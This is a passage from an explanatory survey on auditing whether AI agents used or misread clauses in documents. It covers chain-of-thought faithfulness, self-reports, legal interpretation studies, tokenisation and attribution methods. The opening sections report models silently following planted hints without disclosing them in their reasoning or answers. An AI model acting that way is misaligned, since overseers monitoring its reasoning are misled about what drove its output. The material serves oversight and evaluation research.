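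When a hint influenced its answer, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged this in its reasoning 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. The rate depended heavily on the hint. When the researchers inserted an incorrect earlier answer as if the model had given it, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged that answer's influence only 6% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that another 2025 study, which used six other kinds of hint, found rates of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

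Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method explained more of the variation than model size did. The exact percentages are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

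Models acknowledge what influenced them less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an answer. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. An auditor who keeps only the finished letter would therefore miss most of the acknowledgements.

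Models also differ in how often they follow a hint without mentioning it. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (October 2026), Dhoot, Hao and Roe tested eleven models on questions the models could answer correctly. (A CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's written reasoning.) The simple hint was a wrong answer in a tag next to the question. The researchers measured how often a model chose that answer without mentioning the hint, then subtracted how often it chose the same answer when there was no hint. The difference was 38 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 3 points for gpt-oss-120b.

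Other hints required a calculation, such as converting the letters X and D to numbers, adding them and taking the remainder after division by four. Most models rarely followed these hints without writing out the calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 followed them often, but almost always openly. This is encouraging for tasks that models need to work out in writing, such as calculating the date on which a tenancy ends. Copying "three months" from a clause requires no such work, so a model that doesn't mention the clause may still have used it.

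### Hints that arrive in a file

Most of these experiments put the hint in the user's message, whereas an agent receives the lease from a tool. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters. They asked 15 open-weight models for opinions on topics such as resettling refugees and gave them information about the user's political or ethical preferences. They put the same text in either the user's message or a tool result. The text either summarized the preference directly or contained raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

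The main measure was

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states a decision to follow it)

If half the answers followed the preference and 60% of those included such a statement, silent adoption would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. For every model, silent adoption was higher when the text came from a tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points. It was also higher with raw material than with a summary in 28 of 30 comparisons.

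Asking the models to name their sources and explain how each shaped the answer did not reliably narrow the gap between tool results and user messages. The gap narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about the user's message.

The measure is stricter than a document audit needs because it counts only reasoning that explicitly includes a decision to adapt the answer, not reasoning that just mentions the email. Models may also be more open about using a lease than about using a user's private opinions. Even so, the result is a reason not to apply disclosure rates from ordinary chat to an agent that reads files.

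### Training a model to predict the effect of a deletion

When researchers ask a model directly whether a passage affected its answer, they are asking it to predict what would happen if the passage were deleted, so they can check the reply by deleting it. Li, Guo and colleagues used such experiments as training data in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in November 2025). They added a line such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions, recorded the model's answer, then removed the hint and recorded the answer again. They chose the questions so that the answer changed for about half of them.

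They then trained a copy of the model, the explainer, to predict whether the original model's answer would change and what it would become. Training minimised

loss = −log P(recorded outcome | question about the deletion)

If deleting the hint changed the answer from B to C, the loss fell as the explainer gave that outcome a higher probability. The table shows how well three explainers predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour on new questions.

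| Explainer | Whole outcome correct | F1 for whether the answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 44.4% |

The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although a change occurred in about half the cases, so its usual reply that the hint made no difference was almost useless as evidence. A current frontier model may do better, but a tester would have to measure that before relying on its replies.

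Li and colleagues interpret Qwen's advantage over Llama as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. A simpler possibility is that the trained copy effectively answers the question without the hint and compares the result with the hint. The trained copy of Qwen would do this better than Llama because it gives the same answers as the original Qwen. Either ability would be useful to an auditor, but predicting the effect of one short hint is much easier than predicting that of one clause in a forty-page lease. The researchers warn that such reports need checking against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

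### Locating an altered sentence

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (November 2026) tested a different kind of self-report in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences. Without changing the text, they added a large vector to the model's internal values for every word in one sentence, then asked the model which sentence had been altered.

The model was right 89.6% of the time when the change was in the first layer and 37.7% when it was in the seventh, compared with 11.1% for guessing. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal values, was right 99.1% of the time for changes in the first layer. A probe also found the sentence more often than chance in an untrained network. The change evidently leaves an easily detected trace, so a model could locate it without any general ability to inspect its own calculations.

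Reporting whether a passage was used is a different task from the altered-sentence test. The model would have to compare its answer with the one it would have given without the passage, and an ordinary passage has no artificial disturbance to mark it out. A model could pass the altered-sentence test every time and still be wrong about whether the notice clause affected its letter.

### When to collect a report

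A model's reports about which passages it used are most useful for deciding what to test. If the model cites three clauses of a long lease, a tester can start by deleting those instead of trying every sentence. The reports can also help people predict what a model will do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations improved predictions of a model's answers to altered questions, though how much they helped depended on how the researchers altered the questions.

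That benefit can disappear when the explanation leaves out an important influence. Luo and colleagues tested questions on which a hint had changed the answer. A predictor given Gemma-4-12B's explanations did worse than one given only its answers. An audit looks for hidden influences like these, so it needs a separate check for each kind of report:

| What the model reports | Test that should check it |
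|---|---|
| A citation | Read the passage to check support; delete or contradict every copy to check influence |
| Reasoning that credits a passage | Delete or contradict every copy |
| Reasoning that doesn't mention a passage | Remove all the uncredited material and ask again |
| "My answer would be the same without it" | Delete the passage and run the model |

Luo and colleagues developed the third test to correct answers automatically. A second model lists the pieces of information in the input and removes those that the explanation doesn't credit. The original model then answers the shortened question without access to its first response. With Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation between how much each piece of information affected the answer and how often the explanation credited it rose from 0.27 to 0.87.

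An auditor can use the same procedure, removing the pages the letter doesn't credit and comparing the two answers. If the letter credits only page 31 and the notice period changes without the other pages, something on those pages affected the answer, perhaps the definition on page 2. If nothing changes, the model didn't need those pages for that answer. The test can't show that the model used page 31 unless the auditor also deletes or contradicts that page.

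## Comparing human and model interpretations of the same words

Deleting or contradicting a clause can show that an agent's letter depends on it, but not how the agent interpreted the clause. An American and a British reader would both rely on the word "tabled" in the committee's minutes and draw opposite conclusions. To detect a misreading, a tester gives people and the model identical plain text, so that file conversion or character encoding can't cause a difference, and asks them questions whose answers depend on how they interpret the text.

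### An ambiguous notice clause

Suppose the tenancy began on 1 January 2026 and the lease says, "The tenant may end this agreement after the first year by giving three months' notice." On the early reading, the tenant can give notice during the first year as long as the agreement ends after that year. On the late reading, the tenant can't give notice until the first year is over.

Asking about a specific case works better than asking what the clause means, because many people would just repeat the clause. For example, the tester could ask, "The tenant gives notice on 1 November 2026 and moves out on 1 February 2027. Has the tenant ended the agreement properly?" The answer is yes on the early reading and no on the late one. A control question about a tenant who gives only one month's notice also helps. The answer is no on both readings, so anyone who answers yes has probably misunderstood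 something else.

The counts below are invented.

| Who answered | Yes | No | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tenants | 62 | 38 | 62% |
| 40 housing lawyers | 12 | 28 | 30% |
| One model, 100 runs | 97 | 3 | 97% |

Comparing one reply from the model with one tenant's answer would reveal very little. They would disagree 39% of the time:

0.97 × 0.38 + 0.03 × 0.62 = 0.39

Two tenants would disagree 47% of the time (2 × 0.62 × 0.38). The model agrees with tenants more often than they agree among themselves because it nearly always gives the majority answer. The full counts show a 35-point gap that isn't visible in this agreement rate. The model would disagree with the lawyers 69% of the time, compared with 42% for two lawyers, which is more than ordinary human disagreement can explain.

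A hundred runs of one model show only how consistently that model answers one wording of the question, so they are not equivalent to a hundred readers. If the tester instead asked whether the tenant had "failed to end the agreement" and the share of runs giving the early reading fell from 97% to 40%, the original figure would reflect the wording of the question more than the clause.

The question also draws the agent's attention to an issue it might not consider when writing a letter, so it is worth giving the agent its real task as well, such as working out the earliest date the tenant can leave. An answer of 1 January 2027 implies the early reading, and 1 April implies the late one.

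### Insurance disputes in nine wordings

Much of the evidence comes from law, because US courts often have to decide how an ordinary reader would understand a disputed word. In 2024, the federal judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a case about whether a contractor's insurance covered an in-ground trampoline. He later asked about "physically restrained". Waldon and colleagues (2025) edited these two queries slightly and got the opposite judgements. Because they chose the edits to reverse the judgements, their result shows that such reversals are possible but not how common they are.

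Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this more systematically. They used 138 short insurance disputes from an earlier study, in which more than 1,300 native English speakers had given about 30 answers per dispute. In one, an accident damages a GPS device inside a car, and the reader has to decide whether the device counts as a car "accessory". The researchers asked 15 models about each dispute, wording the question in nine ways, such as "yes or no", "no or yes" and "do you disagree with the following statement".

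Instead of sampling many answers, they measured the probability the model gave to each answer and calculated

Δ = P(covered) − P(not covered)

If the probabilities matched people's answers perfectly, the share of people answering "covered" would be 0.5Δ + 0.5. For example, a Δ of 0.6 would mean that 80% of people answered "covered".

Three models each gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the basic yes-or-no question. GPT-4's probabilities matched the human answers best, accounting for 60% of the variation, but they were more extreme. As Δ went from −1 (certainly not covered) to 1 (certainly covered), the fitted share of people answering "covered" rose by only 52 percentage points instead of 100. In one dispute, paint leaked from a cracked bathtub, and the policy covered water escaping from an "internal source". GPT-4's Δ was 0.85, which would correspond to about 93% of people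 answering "covered", but only 17% did.

Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same answer in all nine wordings. This figure exaggerates the problem, because some of the wordings contain double negatives that confuse people too. The human participants answered only one version of each question, so nobody knows how much their answers would have varied. GPT-4 gave the same answer in at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 disputes. Across all the models, however, answers were unanimous for only a third of items even without the four most disruptive wordings.

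Most of these models were small, and several had no training beyond predicting text. Purushothama and colleagues chose them to test the argument that exposure to huge amounts of text is enough to learn ordinary meaning. The results are strong evidence against that argument, but they tell us little about current products. Purushothama and colleagues report that a 2026 follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider found that when GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its answers changed relatively little with the wording but still didn't correlate well with people's. If that result holds for other recent models, asking the same question in several ways will no longer reveal most misreadings, because the model will give the same answer each time even when people would answer differently.

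Newer models can still be sensitive to wording, though. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote legal scenarios in the words a calm layperson might use, and then in those of a distressed one. The rewording barely affected some of the three frontier models tested but affected others much more, and the effect also varied by area of law. A tester therefore has to repeat the check on the model in use, with the relevant kind of document.

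Researchers also disagree about what counts as instability. Choi (2025) generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract scenarios and found that models' probabilities varied considerably. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) objects that the study reports this spread but not how often the final verdict changed. The objection is fair, since a fall from 95% to 75% leaves the verdict the same. But Purushothama and colleagues counted verdict changes directly and found many, at least in older models.

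### Agreement with readers and with judges

Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, reached a more favourable conclusion using 180 real disputes in which a judge had claimed to follow the plain meaning of the text. Martínez asked 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 non-lawyers to interpret the disputed words, then gave the same material to models including GPT-4.1 and o3. Typically, about three-quarters of participants favoured the same interpretation, and the court had chosen it in about four cases out of five. The best model matched the majority about as often as the courts had.

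A model might have done well by remembering the court's decision, so Martínez asked it to name each case. It failed in 90% to 95% of trials. A model can remember a ruling without the case's name, but memory of the ruling wouldn't explain why the best model also sided with the majority in many cases where the judge hadn't.

The two studies report similar figures. GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority answer in 83% of the insurance disputes, but the researchers used the human answers to set the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered", which inflates the model's accuracy. They consider an error in about one dispute in six unacceptable for a court, while Martínez finds a similar error rate no worse than that of judges. Neither rate applies to a typical lease clause, because the researchers chose disputes in which the meaning was open to question.

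Martínez also found that asking the model what percentage of ordinary readers would say yes roughly halved the error in its estimates, compared with asking it yes or no many times and counting the answers. The percentage question tests how well the model predicts other people's readings, but an agent writing a letter acts on its own reading. Comparing the two can still help identify clauses that a person should check. For example, an agent's letter might assume that the tenant can give notice early, while the same model predicts that only 60% of readers would agree.

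A model may underestimate how much people disagree, even when its typical answer is close to theirs. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, surveyed 500 people and 26 models on 25 quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering for repairs. About half the people gave a reasonable amount and the others an ideal one. Each model gave a reasonable amount 20 times. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but varied less, and the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The researchers removed extreme answers from both groups, so a few odd replies from people can't explain the difference.

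The models had to give a number without any reasoning or background, which may have made their answers more uniform than they would be in practice. Still, if several models reviewing a contract all interpret "reasonable notice" as 24 hours, their agreement is weak evidence that tenants and landlords would agree too.

A tester can also change one fact and see whether people and the model respond the same way. For example, adding "The tenant may give notice at any time" to the lease should move both people and the model towards the early reading. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, points out that studies of this kind can leave open whether a model's rating of 4 means the same as a person's. A model could shift in the right direction and still be far more certain than people are, so the tester needs to compare the ratings themselves as well as how much they change.

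### Summaries that broaden a finding

A misreading in a summary may be just a few missing words. Suppose a paper states that a drug "reduced attacks in 112 adults with mild asthma" and the summary that it "reduces asthma attacks". Every word of the summary comes from the paper, but the claim now covers children and people with severe asthma.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They classed a conclusion as general if it had any of three features:

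- It described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It put a result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

They then compared each summary with its source. The table shows the share of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that contained a general conclusion. Of the abstracts themselves, 20% contained one.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
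|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for all three models. A model may respond to that request by writing in a more authoritative tone, though the experiment doesn't test this. Summaries by the Claude models didn't differ significantly from the originals.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of full medical articles with expert summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a general conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained one, for instance, this odds ratio would give 68% for the models, which is about 2.3 times the experts' rate, not 4.85 times.

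The definition is strict, since it counts changing "reduced" to "reduces", which is often just a matter of style. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that broad conclusions can be justified, and they didn't judge whether these ones were. They tested their newest models in March 2025, so the tests need repeating on current models.

The summaries also don't show whether a model misread the paper or understood it and wrote loosely. The tester could give the model the paper and ask, "Did the study include anyone with severe asthma?" A correct answer would suggest that the model can identify the study's limits but dropped them while writing, so a clearer request might fix the summary. A wrong answer would suggest that the model misread the paper, and asking for more careful wording wouldn't fix that.

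### Words that steer models in unexpected ways

A single word can also affect a model in ways its ordinary meaning doesn't suggest. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, found this while teaching new words to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. They added one token to its vocabulary and trained only that token's vector, using examples in which a request for "a [new word] answer" got a single-sentence reply.

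Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, and one of its suggestions was "lack". The phrase "Give me a lack answer" barely makes sense to a person, but adding it to questions cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a much stronger model and had never encountered the new word, yet its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

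They tested each suggested synonym by putting it into the request and calculating

effect = (score with the synonym − ordinary score) / (score of the training examples − ordinary score)

For "lack", this is (15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9), or 65% of the way from Gemma's ordinary answers to the single-sentence examples. In other tests, "unrivaled" moved answers 25% of the way towards flattery, and "precise" moved them 48% of the way towards very short text. At that rate, someone who asked Gemma for a precise answer would get about 450 words instead of nearly 800, and might not realise that the word "precise" had shortened it.

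The most effective synonym for each concept had an average effect of only 39%, and some had almost none. The idea that people don't share these senses rests on the researchers' own judgement. Someone asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that the speaker wanted a short one. Hewitt and colleagues would need to give people the same requests and compare their answers with the models' to establish that only models understand the words this way. The experiments also used the words in instructions to the model, so they don't show that an odd word in a lease would have a similar effect.

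The substitution test is still useful for documents. A tester can ask a few people to put a suspect word into plainer language, replace the word with their version and run the agent again. If the agent read "tabled" as the British committee did, changing it to "put forward for discussion" should make little difference to its report. If the report stops describing the motion as shelved, the agent had read the word in the American sense.

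### Warning signs in the input probabilities

Comparing readings takes time, so it would help to know which sentences a model is likely to misread. In September 2025, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, proposed a method that uses only the probabilities a model assigns to the words it receives. It calculates four quantities for each token:

- **Surprisal** is −log₂ P(token | earlier text). A token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.
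- **Entropy** measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens at that point. Two equally likely candidates give 1 bit.
- **Confidence-weighted surprisal** adds a penalty if the model's probabilities are far from a reference that gives the actual token 0.9.
- **Contextual influence** is the change in the log-probability of the next token when the current one is removed. If "tape" has a probability of 0.2 after "cut through the red" and 0.0125 after "cut through the", the influence of "red" is log₂ 16, or 4 bits.

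The method summarises these quantities over the whole sentence, the phrase, the words on either side of it and the rest of the sentence. Other features capture patterns that linguists associate with figurative language. In a fixed idiom, for example, each word should be easier to predict than the last, so surprisal should fall steadily. A metaphor may cause a sudden change at the end of the phrase. A small classifier then learns from past mistakes to predict whether the model will misclassify a phrase as literal or figurative.

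The table compares the full set of features with the sentence's average log-probability alone. The scores are F1 for detecting the model's mistakes with a small neural network classifier.

| Model | Features | Idiom | Metaphor, MOH-X data | Metaphor, TroFi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Average log-probability | 85% | 77% | 89% |
| | Full set | 82% | 64% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Average log-probability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
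| | Full set | 50% | 11% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Average log-probability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Full set | 28% | 12% | 35% |

The high scores for the smallest model are misleading. If a model is wrong about a share q of the sentences, a detector that flags every sentence has an F1 of 2q / (1 + q), which is 77% when q is 62%. Several simple baselines had identical scores of 77% on the MOH-X data, which suggests that they were flagging everything. There was little or no gain on idiom and metaphor for models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, although the paper describes the gains as especially large for small models.

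On the larger models, the new features detect something that the average misses, but too little to rely on. They also depend on knowing which phrase might cause trouble, and a lease doesn't mark that phrase as the datasets did. With only features of the whole sentence, the scores for Qwen2.5 14B fell to 6%, 10% and 26%.

Another reason to doubt that this approach will find many misreadings in documents is that probabilities measure how unexpected a word is, not how unexpected its sense is. "The member tabled the motion" is an ordinary sentence in both Britain and the United States, so its probabilities may not indicate a misreading. The method is better suited to unusual phrases than to familiar words with two meanings.

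*Generative Gap Filling* argues that people can decide when to be sceptical of a model because the model's uncertainty is measurable. GPT-4's answer about the leaking paint is a counterexample, since the model was nearly certain but most people disagreed with its answer.

### Choosing the human standard

In the invented survey, most tenants chose the early reading and most lawyers chose the late one. The tester should choose which group to compare the model with based on why the reading matters. A tenant deciding when to move out needs to know how a court would probably read the clause, so the lawyers' answers are the better guide. A landlord checking whether tenants will understand a standard lease should use the tenants' answers, even if a court would disagree with them.

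One lawyer's reading is a poor substitute for a panel's. Martínez found that lawyers overestimated how many of their peers would share their view in about 70% of cases, while the model overestimated agreement in about a third. Models were also better than lawyers at predicting how non-lawyers would answer, but did worse at predicting the consensus among lawyers. A model may therefore be least reliable on technical clauses, where a lay reader is also least able to notice a mistake.

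The make-up of a lay panel can also affect how representative a model appears. Patel and colleagues report, as a preliminary finding, that models' answers tended to be closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents, and more favourable to companies and the government than people's answers were overall. If this is right, testing a model against a panel of older graduates would make it look more representative than it is.

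Some clauses have no single correct reading. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that asking a model for a word's ordinary meaning assumes there is one. People can reasonably disagree, for example, about whether a ban on vehicles in a park applies to an ambulance. In the insurance study, people could answer "can't decide", but the models had to choose yes or no. With tenants split 62 to 38, an agent that states either reading as fact leaves out the disagreement, which the tenant needs to know about. The test should therefore let both people and models call the clause ambiguous, and count how often each group does so.

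A model that disagrees with people isn't always wrong. *Judge AI* (2026) gave models an appeal that researchers had earlier given to judges, whose decisions had depended partly on how sympathetic the defendant was. When precedent favoured upholding the lower court's decision, newer models almost always upheld it, whether or not the defendant was sympathetic. Many lawyers would consider that an improvement. But the models were less consistent when precedent favoured overturning the decision. *Judge AI* suggests that they may lean towards upholding decisions because real courts usually do, so some of their apparent adherence to precedent may come from this tendency.

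To find out whether a divergent reading is better, a tester needs evidence other than how many readers chose it. The lease may define "notice" on page 2, or a schedule may give an example with dates. If the example shows a tenant giving notice in month ten and leaving in month thirteen, the early reading is right, even if all 40 lawyers missed the schedule and chose the late one.

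## Limits set by tokenisation and continuous computation

Even when a person and a model receive identical plain text, the person sees letters on a screen while the model calculates with tokens and vectors. No step of that calculation marks a passage as read or skipped. A careful tester can avoid some of the problems this causes, but others apply to every method.

### How a tokeniser builds its vocabulary

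Most language models use byte-pair encoding or something close to it. The method starts with single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text, and merges that pair into a new piece. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Suppose the sample contains "rent" five times, "lend" three times and "sent" twice:

1. "e" and "n" occur together ten times, more than any other pair, so the first new piece is "en".
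2. "en" and "t" now occur together seven times, which gives "ent".
3. "r" and "ent" occur together five times, which gives "rent".

If training stops there, the tokeniser applies the same merges, in the same order, to any new text. It turns "rent" into one token and "lent" into two, "l" and "ent". The misspelling "rnet" stays as four separate letters because no merge applies to it. The pieces depend on how often letters occur together, so token boundaries may not fall where a reader would divide a word.

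### Look-alike and invisible characters

The Cyrillic letter "е" looks the same as the Latin "e" in most fonts, so a person would not notice if it replaced the "e" in "rent". But none of the three merges would apply, and the tokeniser would split the word into pieces. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) describes how such look-alikes, known as homoglyphs, disrupt the programs that linguists use to count words. One short sentence with emojis and homoglyphs had 8 items by a human count, but one program counted 9 and two others counted 13. These programs split text differently from a language model's tokeniser, but both work on the stored characters, not their shapes.

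The zero-width joiner is a character used to combine neighbouring symbols into one picture, so a single emoji of a woman juggling can consist of five stored characters. Inside the word "rent", the joiner is normally invisible, but it separates the letters for the tokeniser. Similarly, "é" can be stored as one character or as "e" followed by a combining accent, and the two versions can produce different tokens.

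Normalisation, which converts text to a standard form, makes the two versions of "é" identical but leaves the Cyrillic "е" unchanged because it is a different letter. A stronger form also replaces styled characters with plain ones, but it turns "10²" into "102", which would be a serious error in a contract. It is safer to list the unusual characters in the extracted text and flag any word that mixes alphabets, although formulas and foreign names will cause some false alarms.

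A capable model may still work out the altered word from context, so different tokens don't prove that it misread the word. But if an agent searches the lease for "rent", an ordinary search will skip the word with the Cyrillic letter, and the agent may never open that page.

### Deletions that change neighbouring tokens

Some tokenisers split long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1234567 becomes "123", "456" and "7". If a tester deletes the first digit, the tokens become "234" and "567". Every token has changed, so the tester can't attribute a change in the answer to the missing "1" alone. Deleting an invisible character from the middle of "rent" has a similar effect, because the pieces on either side merge into one token.

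The tester can check for this by tokenising the document before and after the deletion and confirming that the tokens outside the deleted passage are unchanged. Deletions of whole sentences or paragraphs usually pass, although a leading space can still change how the first word after the cut is tokenised.

A model can also produce the same visible word from different token sequences. With the small vocabulary above, "rent" could be one token or "r" followed by "ent". The word's exact probability is the sum over all the sequences that spell it, for example 0.80 + 0.01 = 0.81. The usual sequence normally accounts for nearly all of the total, so ignoring the others does little harm. But when a tester copies a commercial model's answer into an open stand-in, the stand-in's tokeniser splits the text again, and its tokens may differ from the ones the commercial model produced. Comparisons between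 models should therefore use whole words or sentences.

### Combining token scores into word scores

Most methods that work inside the model give a score to each token, while a reviewer wants to know about words and clauses. Suppose one word has three tokens with scores of 0.02, 0.30 and 0.10, and another has a single token with a score of 0.25. The ranking depends on how the tester combines them:

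| Rule | Three-token word | One-token word | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.42 | 0.25 | Three-token word |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.25 | Three-token word |
| Mean | 0.14 | 0.25 | One-token word |

Summing token scores makes sense for Shapley values and integrated gradients, which divide a total effect among the parts. For scores that are always positive, such as attention weights, the sum favours words that the tokeniser splits. The mean can hide a single important token. If "three" scores 0.30 in a 40-token notice clause and every other token scores zero, the clause averages 0.0075 and looks unimportant. AttnTrace uses the five highest-scoring tokens, which is a compromise between the mean and the maximum.

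Summing token scores can also make influential text look unused. If two words in a clause score 0.30 and −0.29, the total is 0.01, although both had a strong effect. Taking the largest score regardless of sign would reveal them, but a long passage is more likely to contain a high score by chance. Deleting the whole clause and measuring the effect once avoids having to choose a rule for combining scores. Token scores are better used to decide which clauses to delete first.

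### Where the meaning of a word goes

After the first layer, the vector at each position describes more than the token at that position. For example, in "The notice period is three months.", attention in the first layer can copy information about "three" to the position of "months". In the second layer, attention can copy information from "months", which now includes "three", to the full stop. By the middle of the model, the vector at the full stop may contain information about much of the clause.

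Later positions in the text can copy information from earlier ones, which is why a full stop can get a high attention score. Because of this copying, blanking out a word's vector can give a different result from deleting the word. If a tester blanks out the vector for "three" in a late layer, the answer may not change, because later positions already contain the information. Deleting "three" from the text removes those copies too, since the model recalculates everything.

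*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) derives an upper limit on how sensitive the final vector can be to each token. The limit is a sum over every route from the token to the end of the text, weighted by the attention along each route. In a five-token text and a two-layer model, the first token has five routes to the final position, because it can pass through any of the five positions after the first layer. The last token has one. With three layers, the first token has 15 routes and the last still has one. Early text therefore has more routes to the output, which may partly explain why some models retrieve facts better from the start of a context than from the middle. But the limit can't be used to show that a particular clause had any influence, because it is only an upper limit and its derivation treats the attention weights as fixed.

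Too much mixing can also blur the differences between tokens. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) links the heavy attention models give the first token to the need to limit this mixing. If that is right, a large attention weight on the first word of a lease may mean only that the attention head was adding little information.

### Why no passage has exactly zero influence

Attention weights also come from softmax, which gives a positive weight to every token that a head can attend to. Any threshold for calling a token unused is therefore partly arbitrary. If 10,000 tokens of a lease each had a weight of 0.00001, each would fall below a threshold of 0.0001, but together they would receive a tenth of the head's attention.

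Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a stronger result. Let r(s) be the final vector at the last token of text s. For any two texts s and s′ within the model's context limit,

if s ≠ s′, then r(s) ≠ r(s′), with probability 1.

A function with this property is injective, which means that it never gives two inputs the same output. The theorem covers transformers in which information flows only forwards, and it makes several assumptions:

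- Every component is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Common functions such as GELU satisfy it.
- Training starts from random values drawn from a continuous distribution.
- Training takes a finite number of gradient steps, each with a step size between 0 and 1.
- The vocabulary and the maximum context length are finite.
- The calculation uses exact real numbers.

The proof considers how the distance between the final vectors of two texts varies with the model's parameters. Because the model is a real-analytic function of its parameters, this distance is either zero for all parameters or zero only on a set with no volume, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. One set of parameters that separates the texts rules out the first case, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by making an attention head focus on the first token where the texts differ. Randomly initialised parameters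 therefore have probability zero of falling in the exceptional set, and they show that training doesn't move the parameters into it. Someone can still build an exception by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical starting vectors.

They also compared about five billion pairs of real prompts and found no pair with the same final vector. Their recovery algorithm, SIPIT, reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small's internal vectors without error. It had access to the vectors at every position, which is easier than working from the last one alone.

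*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) sketches a proof that extends the result from vectors to next-token probabilities. Under the same assumptions, removing even the clause on parking would change the probabilities for the tenant's letter. Strictly speaking, the model never ignores anything, so the definition of an ignored passage needs a tolerance.

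In their main experiment, they told a model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then searched for the instruction that best predicted 10,000 of the resulting answers. In 18 of 20 runs, the search found a prompt that named the right animal. The instruction had faintly influenced the numbers, but hardly anyone would say the model had used it to write them.

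### Information that a model keeps but doesn't use

The injectivity theorem is easy to mistake for a proof that models use everything they receive. It shows that the final vector differs between texts, but the difference may have almost no bearing on the answer. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, give a formula that makes this clear for a choice between two answers. Let z be the final vector with a passage present, z′ the vector without it, and v the direction that separates the two answers. The log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, change by

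(z − z′) · v = length of (z − z′) × length of v × cosine of the angle between them

Suppose the answers are "three" and "two", v is (2, 0) and z is (1, 1). The log-odds of "three" are then 2, which gives it a probability of 88%. Deleting the parking clause moves z a distance of 5, to (1, −4), but the log-odds stay at 2 because the change is at right angles to v. Deleting another passage moves z only 0.5, to (0.5, 1), but the probability falls to 73%.

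Chlenski and colleagues tested models on yes-or-no questions about short passages, removing one sentence at a time. The size of the internal change in one open model typically explained 6.5% of the variation in another model's deletion scores, while average attention explained 0.5% and the first model's own deletion scores explained 40%. Comparing different models lowers all three figures, but that alone can't account for the large gap between attention and deletion.

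The distinction matters for a common experiment in which researchers train a classifier to recover a fact from a model's vectors. If the theorem holds, the whole text is recoverable in principle, so a successful classifier shows that the model kept the fact, but not that it used it. A failed classifier is weak evidence that the fact is missing. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, reconstructed 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's vectors, and 97.5% with a longer and wider search. Most failures involved common function words whose starting vectors have many close neighbours. SIPIT recovered every prompt in a set of 100 such failures, so the vectors still contained the missing words.

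### What rounding removes

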